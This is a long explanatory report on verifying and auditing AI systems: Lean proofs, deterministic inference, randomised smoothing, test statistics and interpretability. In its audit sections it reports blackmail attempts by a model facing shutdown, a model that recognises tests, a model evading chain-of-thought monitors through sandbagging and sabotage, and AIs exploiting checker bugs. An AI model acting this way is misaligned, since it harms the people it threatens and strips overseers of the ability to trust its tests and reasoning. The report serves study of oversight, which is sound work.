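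The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Head Topics' *Anthropic Staffer Claims AI Solved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, expects the path from announcement to real understanding to be long and difficult. For now, the computer check is as close to a confirmation as anyone can offer, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

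Mathematicians want a proof to explain why a theorem is true, while an engineer checking whether a valve controller is safe may be content to know that the theorem holds. But the engineer still has to be sure what the theorem means, and hardly any engineering claim has been scrutinized as much as the Riemann hypothesis.

### Whether the theorem is the right one

Suppose the firm with the payment agent asks an AI to prove that its gate never sends more than 10,000 without a second signature. Somebody writes this formally as "if amount(*p*) > 10,000, the list of valid signatures on *p* has at least two entries." The AI finds a proof and the kernel accepts it. But a manager who signs twice also adds two entries to the list, so one dishonest manager can still send any amount. The specification should have required signatures from two different people.

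The MIT notes call this "specification risk" and leave it to people to manage, because Lean cannot check whether a statement means what its author intended. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can give the name "TheRiemannHypothesis" to a complicated statement that isn't the Riemann hypothesis. Lean's notation is so flexible that a user can redefine the whole numbers and then prove something that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but isn't. Comparing a theorem with Mathlib's version guards against such tricks, but no similar library exists for what a particular firm wants from its payment software.

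An Anthropic experiment from December 2026 suggests how much depends on knowing the right rule. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the code of four widely used programs, which contained 21 bugs that people had already found and fixed in later versions. In one method, the model tried to write an informal proof that the code was correct, one that no kernel would check. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* gives the number of bugs found with each method:

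| Method | Given only the code | Also given the rule that the bug broke |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 | 20 |
| Fuzzing with AI help | 0 | 1 |

The model found nearly every bug once the researchers gave it the exact rule that the code broke. The task would be harder in practice, because an owner who didn't know about the bug would have to write down every rule the program should follow and might leave out the broken one.

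Models are getting better at working out the rules for themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs by reviewing the code alone, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory explains part of this, since some newer models could recall at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed through 2024 without seeing any code. On the nine bugs that no model recognised, the three models found zero, one and five respectively. The improvement therefore seems real, though Mythos 5.2 still missed four.

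If an AI suggests a rule missing from the specification, the firm can add it, but a person still has to decide whether the rule is right. Code shows what a program does, but it may not show whether the firm meant to let one manager sign twice.

### The machine, the checker and the runtime

A correct theorem about a program can also fail to protect the people who run it. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a file compressor that ten AI agents built and proved correct in Lean. One of its theorems states that, for any data under a gigabyte, compressing it and then decompressing it returns the original. (A program that copied its input unchanged in both directions would satisfy that theorem too, but the agents also proved others.)

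In April 2026 the blogger removed the theorems and documentation from lean-zip, so that Claude wouldn't know anyone had verified the code, and told Claude to attack it. After about 106 million fuzzing runs, Claude had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. It did crash the part that reads archive file headers, but nobody had proved anything about that part.

Claude also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n*. A 64-bit computer can count up to 2^64 − 1 and then starts again from 0. A malicious file of 156 bytes can set *n* to 2^64 − 1, which makes 24 + *n* come out as 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, and any data the program reads in beyond that can overwrite other data in memory. The theorems about lean-zip were still true, but they assumed that the runtime reserves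 as much memory as the program needs. A fix was awaiting approval that month.

The runtime bug shows that Lean's website claims too much for software when it says that Lean's small kernel "guarantees absolute correctness" in mathematics, software and hardware. Even in mathematics, the claim assumes that the kernel has no bugs. Lean's manual, by contrast, recommends extra checks for high-risk cases and lists "unaligned AI" as one of them. If developers reward an AI whenever a checker accepts its proof, exploiting a bug in the checker may be easier for the AI than proving the theorem.

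One of the recommended tools, comparator, runs the untrusted proof in a sandbox, a restricted area from which it should not be able to affect the rest of the computer. It then confirms that the proof establishes the agreed statement. According to Lean's documentation, this guarantee assumes, among other things, that the sandbox works and the kernel is correct. If the user adds the independent checker nanoda, only one of the two kernels has to be correct. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem if standard set theory is sound.

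Few checkers in everyday use have had such attention. Linux has one that examines small programs before they run in the core of the operating system. While looking for new bugs, Anthropic's researchers found more than 100 in that checker. They also found that the compiler for Rust, a language popular for its protection against memory errors, could accept supposedly safe code that used memory after the program had freed it. Another flaw could have let a security chip run unverified firmware, which the chip is meant to prevent. A rule layer for AI agents is also a checker, and it can still have bugs even though it is much smaller than its model.

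### Proofs about software, not about the AI

These proofs, which Claude wrote, are about numbers, image decoders and file compressors, not about how an AI behaves. The proofs in the verification competition are about networks' outputs, but only for networks far smaller than Claude.

Even a proof that the software running a language model is correct does not establish what the model will do. Keystone, one of the cybersecurity projects that ARIA now funds, aims to verify this kind of software. Companies speed up their models with optimizations such as storing the results for text that many requests share. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes the plan to prove that the software still computes the function the model defines when it uses these optimizations. This would rule out bugs that corrupt an answer or mix up two users' requests. But if the weights make the payment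 agent accept a forged invoice, it will still make that mistake on verified software.

Anthropic's FlashProve has a similar limit. It uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular model produced a particular reply. A customer can use it to confirm that a company hasn't substituted a cheaper model, but a harmful reply would come with an equally valid proof. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve works on a model with 400 billion weights, much larger than earlier systems of this kind could handle in practice. Producing the proof takes about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally. Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the published paper, the protocol verified in Lean and the running code all match, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

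Verified software can still limit what a badly behaved model can do. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests several targets, such as logs that provably record everything and networks that provably cap how much data an AI agent can send out. Suppose such a network lets out at most 1 gigabyte a day. A model with 405 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes, so a thief, whether a person or the model itself, would need more than two years to copy it out. But a list of 10,000 supplier account numbers takes up only about 100 kilobytes, so the agent could send it to a criminal without coming near the limit.

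## What determinism gives and what it costs

An auditor who wants to know which model produced a reply can run the model again and compare the outputs, which takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. But the comparison works only if the same model always gives exactly the same output for the same input. Most services that run language models can't guarantee this, even when their software always picks the most likely token.

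### Why the output varies without random draws

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after almost every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In double precision, a common format with about 16 significant digits, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0 because the computer rounds 10^16 + 1 back to 10^16, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. Language models usually run in formats with fewer digits, which round more coarsely. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test that added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and produced 102 different totals.

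The order of addition changes because the number of requests the server handles together varies. A popular explanation is that a graphics chip's many cores finish at unpredictable times and the chip adds their results as they arrive. The lab rejects this for language models, whose normal calculations don't add numbers in order of arrival. When the lab multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on one chip, the results were identical to the last bit.

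To keep the chip busy, a server groups requests from different users into a batch. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, show how the size of the batch can affect a sum. Suppose that the chip has to add four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, for each request. If there is only one request, one core adds *a* + *b*, another adds *c* + *d*, and the chip combines the two results. If there are four requests, the cores have enough to do without splitting the sums, so a single core adds all four numbers in sequence. With the numbers 10^16, 1, −10^16 and 1, splitting the sum gives 0 and adding in sequence gives 1. (The correct total is 2.)

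The server is deterministic in that the same set of requests always produces the same outputs, but no customer controls the whole set. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

The rounding differences are usually tiny and change a token only when two candidates are almost tied. Once a token changes, the model continues from a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to a small Llama model, first one at a time and then in changing batches, and had it write 512 tokens for each. The two outputs for each request typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some agreed to the end. After the first difference, most pairs matched for almost no tokens before differing again.

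### The price of repeatable output

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published a remedy that rewrites the kernels, the small programs that run on the chip, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to a summary on OpenAI's forum, also called *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 runs of one prompt with random draws switched off produced 80 different answers with the old kernels and 1,000 identical answers with the new ones. The blog post *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable* adds that the model was Qwen3-235B and that the original answers were all the same for the first 102 tokens.

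The new kernels took 42 seconds on a speed test that had taken 26, which is 62% longer. No single order of addition is efficient for every batch size. Sums must be split to keep all the cores busy when the batch is small, but splitting them creates extra work when the batch is large.

Other developers soon reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that deterministic mode slowed SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, by an average of 34%. In one test of 50 trials, the normal mode gave 18 different outputs and the deterministic mode gave one. LMSYS still recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

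One user's need for repeatable output can slow a server for everyone. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens a second with 11 requests in SGLang's normal mode. When one of the 11 needed repeatable output, the whole batch had to use slower kernels, and speed fell to 415 tokens a second. Their own system, LLM-42, generates tokens the fast way, then rechecks recent ones in fixed-size blocks only for users who ask for repeatable output. If a recheck gives a different token, the system goes back to the last match and continues from there. This works well when few users need repeatable output. When all of them did, Zhao and colleagues found that LLM-42 was slower than the batch-invariant kernels it was meant to improve on. In their tests, it discarded between 18% and 45% of the tokens it generated, depending on the model.

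Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels and fix the size of the batch, filling empty places with dummy requests. They also process each prompt separately before generation starts. Their system, CoRun, handled 15% to 324% more work than batch-invariant kernels, which had reduced a server's output by up to 74%. It suits busy servers, because on a quiet one dummy requests fill most of the batch. The evidence that CoRun is deterministic includes a mathematical argument and a short test, in which three models each wrote at most eight tokens for each of 32 prompts. Qwen's answers had agreed for 102 tokens before they diverged, so a test this short could miss differences in the text. But the test also required the probabilities of the chosen tokens to match exactly, which would expose many differences before they changed a word.

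The lowest overhead comes from a company's own figures. Alves and colleagues report that EigenAI's main custom kernels run at 95% to 98% of standard speed, though they tested individual kernels rather than busy servers. Every output matched bit for bit across 10,000 runs on two machines with Nvidia's H100 chips, but no outputs matched between an H100 and the older A100. Faulty memory also caused mismatches during testing, so EigenAI's operators must switch on error correction.

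### What counts as the same output

Batch size is only one source of variation. A server may also cut a long prompt into pieces of different lengths, or reuse stored results for text it has already processed, and either can change the order of addition. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines determinism for the whole system instead of for each kernel. The definition covers any two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state for the random draws, on the same model and set-up. Each request has a record of its tokens and the scores from which the software chose each one. The system is deterministic if the shorter record always matches the start of the longer one, bit for bit, whatever else the server was doing.

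They tested two popular programs, vLLM and SGLang, in their deterministic modes. Each mode can use either the FA3 or the Triton kernel for attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another. The table shows the total results across their four kinds of test.

| System | Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights): exact matches out of 784 | Gemma 3 (4 billion weights): exact matches out of 784 |
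|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FA3 | 784 | 209 |
| vLLM, Triton | 784 | 447 |
| SGLang, FA3 | 784 | 291 |
| SGLang, Triton | 402 | 338 |
| Vosti | 784 | 784 |

A customer who had tested only the Llama model might have concluded that vLLM's deterministic mode was fully repeatable. Qin and colleagues point out that a mismatch in the scores isn't necessarily a bug and often won't change the text. But an auditor who compares every bit would still have to explain the mismatch.

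The paper's own system, Vosti, has a two-part proof. The first part shows that the server gives the kernels the same data for a request however it schedules the work, and the second shows that the kernels then perform the same operations in the same order. The server code is about 14,000 lines long, and its proof is about 65,000. The proof assumes that the compiler and the chip work correctly, and it covers only one chip at a time. On a workload that was mostly text generation, Vosti was faster than vLLM's deterministic modes but slower than SGLang's, and slower than both programs with their deterministic modes off.

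Large models need several chips, which makes determinism harder to achieve. According to LMSYS, SGLang's deterministic mode at first worked only on one or two chips. With two, the system adds two partial results, and *a* + *b* always equals *b* + *a*, even with rounding. With more chips, engineers also have to fix the order in which the system combines the results. None of these systems is guaranteed to produce the same bits on a different type of chip. Zhao and colleagues also exclude changes to the kernels or the number format, so a routine software update may prevent an exact rerun.

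### What a rerun can establish

An exact rerun is very useful after an accident. Suppose the payment agent sends 8,400 to the wrong account because of a near-tie that goes wrong in one run in 1,000. An investigator would need about 3,000 reruns on an ordinary server to have a 95% chance of seeing the error again, but a deterministic server would reproduce it on the first rerun. The investigator can then remove the invoice's footer, or restore last month's instructions, and see whether the payment changes.

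This requires a complete record. The firm must have kept the weights, the software, the seed and everything the model read, including the results of each database search. The experiments show which parts of the input made a difference, but they may not explain why the model responded to them as it did. (Replaying a rule layer takes much less, and Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, makes exact replay a formal requirement for a layer that puts a price on each of an agent's actions.)

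A rerun can also show that an operator used the model it claimed to use. In EigenAI's scheme, the operator publishes an encrypted copy of each request and reply, with a signed receipt that contains their hashes. Anyone can challenge a reply within a fixed period. A committee then reruns the request inside enclaves, and each member checks whether the result matches the original reply byte for byte. The reply stands if two-thirds of the committee confirm it, with votes weighted by the money each member has put up. Otherwise the operator loses a deposit.

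Let *G* be the operator's profit from cheating, *S* the deposit, and *π* the probability that somebody challenges a given reply. The expected gain from cheating is (1 − *π*)*G* − *πS*, so cheating loses money on average when *π* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *S*). If cheating earns 500 and the deposit is 10,000, challenging 5% of replies is enough to deter it. If the reply decides a bet worth 1 million, the same deposit would deter cheating only if people challenged more than 99% of replies. The scheme also assumes that at least two-thirds of the money behind the committee belongs to honest members.

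The request must also fix the seed. Otherwise an operator could try different seeds until the model gave a convenient answer, and that answer would pass the check. The committee also needs the same type of chip as the operator, because an honest operator who used an H100 could fail a check run on an A100.

Repeatable output makes tests easier to interpret. Zhao and colleagues cite research that ran hosted models repeatedly under supposedly deterministic settings and found that the best and worst results differed by up to 70%. With that much variation, a developer can't easily tell whether new instructions improved the results. LMSYS and its partners made an entire training process repeatable, and two runs produced identical curves.

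But a repeatable score can look more precise than it is. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, its score on another 100 questions of the same kind could easily be anywhere from 72 to 88. Rerunning the original test will give 80 every time, so it doesn't measure this uncertainty.

### Repeatable mistakes

Qin and colleagues describe an extreme case, a program that ignores its input and always outputs the same token. It would meet their definition of determinism but be useless. Repeatability can also help an attacker. If the payment agent uses a public model, a thief who knows the agent's instructions can try thousands of forged invoices on a private copy. An invoice that works there should also work on the firm's agent if the set-up is the same, and the firm would see only that one attempt.

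Always taking the most likely token can also magnify small changes in the input. Suppose the agent has to write "pay" or "hold" and gives "pay" a probability of 50.1%, so it pays every time. If the supplier adds the word "kindly" to the invoice and the probability falls to 49.9%, the agent will never pay. With random draws, the extra word would have lowered the chance of payment by only 0.2 percentage points. Neither method is a sensible way to decide a near-tie about money, and the firm would do better to send such cases to a person.

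### Where random draws help

If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of five, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of including at least one success. Ten deterministic attempts with the same prompt and seed all produce the same output, so if the first fails, the rest do too.

To benefit from multiple attempts, the user needs a way to recognise a successful one. A proof assistant can do this for mathematical proofs. Without such a checker, the user could take the most common answer. That works if the wrong answers are scattered, but fails if the model makes the same mistake half the time.

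For extra attempts to help this much, the one-in-five chance of success must also apply to each individual problem. A model that always solves the same 20% of the problems in a test and never solves the others has the same average, but gains nothing from extra attempts. Repeated attempts also help attackers. If a model has a 1% chance of giving a dangerous answer each time it is asked, somebody who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

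Users can have both varied answers and exact replay. SGLang lets them set a seed for each request, so ten requests with ten recorded seeds can give ten different answers, each of which an auditor can reproduce. Gond and colleagues note that creative work benefits from variation and that only some tasks, such as evaluation and auditing, need determinism.

### Randomised smoothing

Added noise can also provide a mathematical guarantee. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a tight bound for a method called randomised smoothing. Instead of classifying an image once, the method classifies many copies of it, each with different random noise added to every pixel, and takes the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. Let *p*₁ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label and *p*₂ the probability of the runner-up. The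 result cannot change if somebody alters the original image by less than

*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The size of an alteration is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

If *σ* = 0.5, *p*₁ = 0.9 and *p*₂ = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(*p*₂) is −1.28, so *R* is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. In the worst case, the boundary between the images that the network labels "stop sign" and all the others is flat. If 90% of the noisy copies then land on the "stop sign" side, the original image must be 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary, a distance of 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64. Moving the image by less than that leaves it on the same side, so "stop sign" still wins more than half the votes.

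If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker could change one value by almost 0.64 without affecting the result. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a small colour photograph, the same distance allows a change of about 0.0115 (2.9/255) in each. The guarantee would therefore cover the changes of up to 2/255 per pixel that Kaulen used to measure certified accuracy.

The method doesn't require analysing the weights, so it can handle networks much too large for the verifiers in the yearly competition. But we can only estimate *p*₁. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the label "stop sign", we can be 99.9% confident only that *p*₁ is at least about 0.87, which reduces the radius to about 0.56. The estimate takes 1,000 runs for one image and leaves a small chance that the guarantee is false. More noise increases the radius for a given *p*₁, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise. Versions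 for text delete or replace words at random, and their guarantees cover only a limited number of changed words.

The attacker must not know the noise in advance, because someone who knew the seed could look for an image that fools the network on those particular 1,000 copies. The owner can still make the process auditable by publishing a hash of a long random seed beforehand and revealing the seed afterwards. An auditor can then repeat the whole calculation and check that the owner didn't switch seeds. The firm could select payments for human review in the same way, which would keep the selection unpredictable for a thief and repeatable for an auditor.

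### Fixed workflows and free agents

A firm can also gain repeatability by using the model less. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026), written by a Microsoft engineer, describes how the company's cloud network operation gradually turns an agent's successful repairs into ordinary code. A new kind of fault goes to an agent, which investigates freely but needs human approval before it changes anything. If the agent keeps solving that kind of fault in the same way, the platform automatically turns its steps into a hybrid workflow, in which the model only interprets or classifies information. Later the platform may replace the remaining model calls with fixed rules, but only after a person has reviewed them.

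Malik puts reproducibility at about 50% for free agents, 90% for hybrids and 100% for fixed code. After eight months, fixed code handled about 45% of cases, hybrids 30% and free agents 25%. Weighting Malik's figures by these shares gives an overall reproducibility of about 85%, up from 50% at the start. The cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled. These results come from one organisation, without a controlled comparison, and Malik expects smaller gains where most problems are new.

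Fixed code can't adapt to changes the way an agent can. After one firmware update, a command printed its results in a new format, and a fixed workflow could no longer read them. The platform detected the failure and switched back to a hybrid, in which the model handled the new format. This worked because the code failed visibly. If the update had changed the units for speed but kept the same layout, the workflow might have kept running and used the wrong numbers.

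Malik argues that each step towards fixed code preserves or improves safety. In support, Malik lists audit records, reproducibility, compliance and the means of limiting damage, none of which directly measures how often a workflow does harm. By default, the first step requires at least ten successful runs, among other evidence. Ten successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 26%. The 50 successful runs needed for the second step reduce that to about 6%. The tests Malik requires at both steps and the human review of the final code have to catch the rarer failures.

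Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, makes a more general case for handing work to ordinary programs. This doctoral thesis from the University of Hong Kong claims that a language model's accuracy collapses once a problem needs more than a certain number of reasoning steps. Guo says that the limit depends only on the model's number of layers and their width, and puts it at between 19 and 31 steps for twelve designs. No amount of training can move it, according to the thesis, and extra training on ideal examples recovered less than four percentage points of accuracy. Beyond the limit, a system should pass the problem to a tool such as a calculator or a planning program. (The "deterministic" in the title doesn't mean that the model's output is repeatable.)

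Some loss of accuracy over many steps is expected. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 30 steps correctly 74% of the time and 100 steps 37% of the time. Guo claims that accuracy falls faster than this because of how the models are designed. As practical evidence, Guo says that systems with tools beat the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 on a software repair test at about a third of the cost. Both models date from the first half of 2025, and tools could have helped for other reasons, such as by letting a system run its code and see what fails.

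The practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem. The models that Barbieri and colleagues tested gave far more valid investment advice once ordinary code calculated the fees. A firm can measure where its own model starts to make mistakes and hand those steps to ordinary code. It then needs a specification for that code, which is easy to write for a fee but hard for a judgement about whether a supplier seems honest.

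### Frozen and updating models

A perfectly repeatable model still changes its behaviour if its owner retrains it. Regulators of medical devices and aircraft approve a particular design, which is much easier when the model's weights are frozen (kept the same during use).

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 created an exception for changes that the agency has approved in advance, and the agency finalised its guidance for AI software two years later. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the intended changes, their risks, and how it will develop and test them. For example, it might plan to retrain a tumour-detection program whenever hospitals start using a new scanner, and to release the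 new version only if it finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed set of test images.

Aviation regulators have been more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that have finished learning before approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap from the same year distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and treats them as separate problems for safety assurance.

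One reason to freeze a model is that evidence about one set of weights may not apply to the next. If engineers retrained the ACAS Xu networks, they would have to repeat all 186 standard verification problems, which would take at most six hours at 116 seconds or less each. An outside audit of a frontier developer can take months, so a model that changed every week would change many times before such an audit was finished.

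But a frozen model goes out of date. Suppose the firm's fraud detector recognises every current trick, and each month thieves replace 2% of their tricks with new ones it can't recognise. After two years it will recognise 62% of the tricks in use. A frozen detector also gives thieves time to learn what it misses.

Updating in numbered versions is a compromise. Each version stays fixed while in use, and the log records which one made each decision. To be able to replay any incident, the owner must keep every version. For a model with 405 billion weights at two bytes each, saving a new version every day would take about 296 terabytes a year, although storing only the changes might take less. The owner would also have to keep the matching software and working chips of the right type for as long as anyone might want to reopen a case.

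## Whether a learned system can be audited in full

Whether a learned system can be audited in full depends on what the auditor wants to establish: what the system did, how it behaves in general, why it behaves that way, or how its developers made it. Each requires different evidence. For example, an auditor could replay a wrong payment and print every number the model computed, but still not know why the model chose the account it did.

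### What the system did

For the payment agent, this record can be close to complete. If every order passes through the rule layer, the log lists every order. The auditor can check this by comparing the log with the bank's statement, which the firm doesn't control. If the statement shows 41,200 payments and the log shows 41,187, 13 payments bypassed the rule layer.

This check works because the bank records payments. An agent that can also browse the web might send information to a site whose records the auditor will never see. The log also ends with the system's outputs, so a chatbot's log records the advice it gave but not whether anyone followed it.

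### How the system behaves

An auditor also needs to know about cases that haven't happened yet. Suppose the auditor tests the agent on 10,000 independent invoices and finds no wrong payments. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^10,000. This falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.0003, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 0.03%. At that rate, a firm that pays 200,000 invoices a year could still make about 60 wrong payments a year. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

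The tests must also be independent. If the auditor made the 10,000 invoices by writing 100 variants of each of 100 originals, the variants of each original may all succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the 10,000 invoices count as only 100 tests, and the limit rises to about 3%.

The limit applies only to invoices like those in the tests. If 1% of next year's invoices are of a kind that the auditor never tested, the agent might get every one of them wrong. The auditor can then rule out only overall failure rates above about 1.03%. More tests of the old kind would hardly lower that figure, because nearly all of it comes from the untested 1%.

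### Models that recognise tests

A test result is also a poor guide to real use if the model behaves differently during tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well leading models recognise tests, cites a 2025 paper by Needham and colleagues titled *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*.

Recognising a test can change what a model does. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant with access to email. It learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. In 180 runs it never attempted blackmail, but in 71% of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. After the researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of words such as "fake",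 "fictional" and "simulation", it mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or 7%.

If the 180 original runs had been independent tests, an auditor could have concluded with 95% confidence that the blackmail rate was below 1.7%. After the suppression, the rate was about four times that limit. But the runs came from only six versions of the scenario. Suppressing part of the model's computation may also have changed more than its ability to recognise a test. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused and gave ethical reasons.

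An auditor can make tests harder to recognise by using real material, such as last year's invoices. This works for everyday tasks, but there may be no real material for rare and dangerous situations, so the auditor has to invent scenarios, which are easier to spot.

### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many recent models work through a problem in writing before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is the easiest place to look for a model's reasons. A monitoring program can check it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, a 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called this a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

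In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the method had become less reliable with its new model, GPT-6 Astra. The model's system card describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability (quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). The card defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information when the model misbehaves (quoted in the blog post *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*).

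OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control what it writes in its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, and therefore thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

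OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring. It also reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Part of that drop could come from the reduced monitorability, though, if the system that raised the flags relied on the chain of thought. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

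### Reading the activations

Auditors can also look inside the model. A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. These numbers are easy to record but hard to interpret, because a single number usually helps represent many unrelated concepts.

Gurnee and colleagues translate activations into words. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculate which change in the activations would make the model more likely to write that token, now or later, averaged over 1,000 texts. They can then describe any set of activations by listing the words it makes more likely. For example, when the model reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider", a word in neither the question nor the answer. If the researchers replace the "spider" component with the one for "ant", the model answers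 6 instead of 8. Across 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in two of Anthropic's larger models and 54% of the time in a smaller one.

These words capture at most 10% of the activations' variance, a measure of how much the activations vary from one token to the next. The method also finds almost nothing readable in the first third of the layers, and it has no single label for a concept that takes several tokens to name.

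Variance doesn't measure importance, so it would be wrong to conclude that 90% of the model's reasoning is hidden. One experiment split the activations for a concept into the readable part, which held 6% to 7% of the variance, and the rest. Swapping in the readable part of another concept put that concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping in the rest did so in only 5%.

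But some tasks barely use the readable part. In one example, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. Gurnee and colleagues describe such skills as automatic and warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might be automatic too. If years of training examples had taught the payment agent to favour one supplier, it might do so automatically, and an auditor might see nothing suspicious on the list of words.

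The same research gives some support to OpenAI's view that hidden misbehaviour may be limited to simpler tasks. When the researchers suppressed the readable part, the model got much worse at maths problems it had to answer immediately, but did much better when it could write out the steps. The model seems to depend on its written text for long calculations.

Other tools try to describe all the activations instead of only the part that corresponds to words. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. A transcoder uses a similar dictionary to imitate what a layer does. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) describes the basic trade-off. Using fewer features at a time generally makes each one easier to interpret, but it also leaves a larger error, which researchers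 call "dark matter". An explanation that ignores this error may leave out the part that matters to the auditor. (A similar unexplained remainder weakened the compact proofs of small networks.)

It is also hard to check whether the features are the ones the network uses. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests this on a model whose true components are known by design. The transcoder's features resembled the true components 52.6% more closely, on average, than the autoencoder's. Nobody knows the true components of an ordinary model, so an auditor might not know which tool to trust.

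### Models trained to be readable

Developers could instead train models that are easier to understand from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections to trace.

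They trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do the task alone. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One task was to close quoted text with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and a later step copies that information to the end of the text.

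The researchers understood the model well enough to predict some of its mistakes. Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute the average, and the model did use too few brackets when the list was long enough. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. An auditor who understood the circuit would have known to test long lists, whereas random tests with short lists would never have exposed the problem.

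But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems, though they hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020. They studied three circuits closely, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. Even in the sparse models, some parts served several purposes. They also tried connecting a sparse model to an ordinary one to help explain the ordinary model, but describe the results as preliminary.

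Later work applied the idea to single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers can explain a large share of a sparse model's weights one at a time, if they count the weights that are zero, but not an ordinary model's. Gao and colleagues also say that highly capable models might do some complex tasks in ways that no simple description fits. If so, an auditor could have an accurate explanation that is too long for anyone to follow.

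### Searching for planted faults

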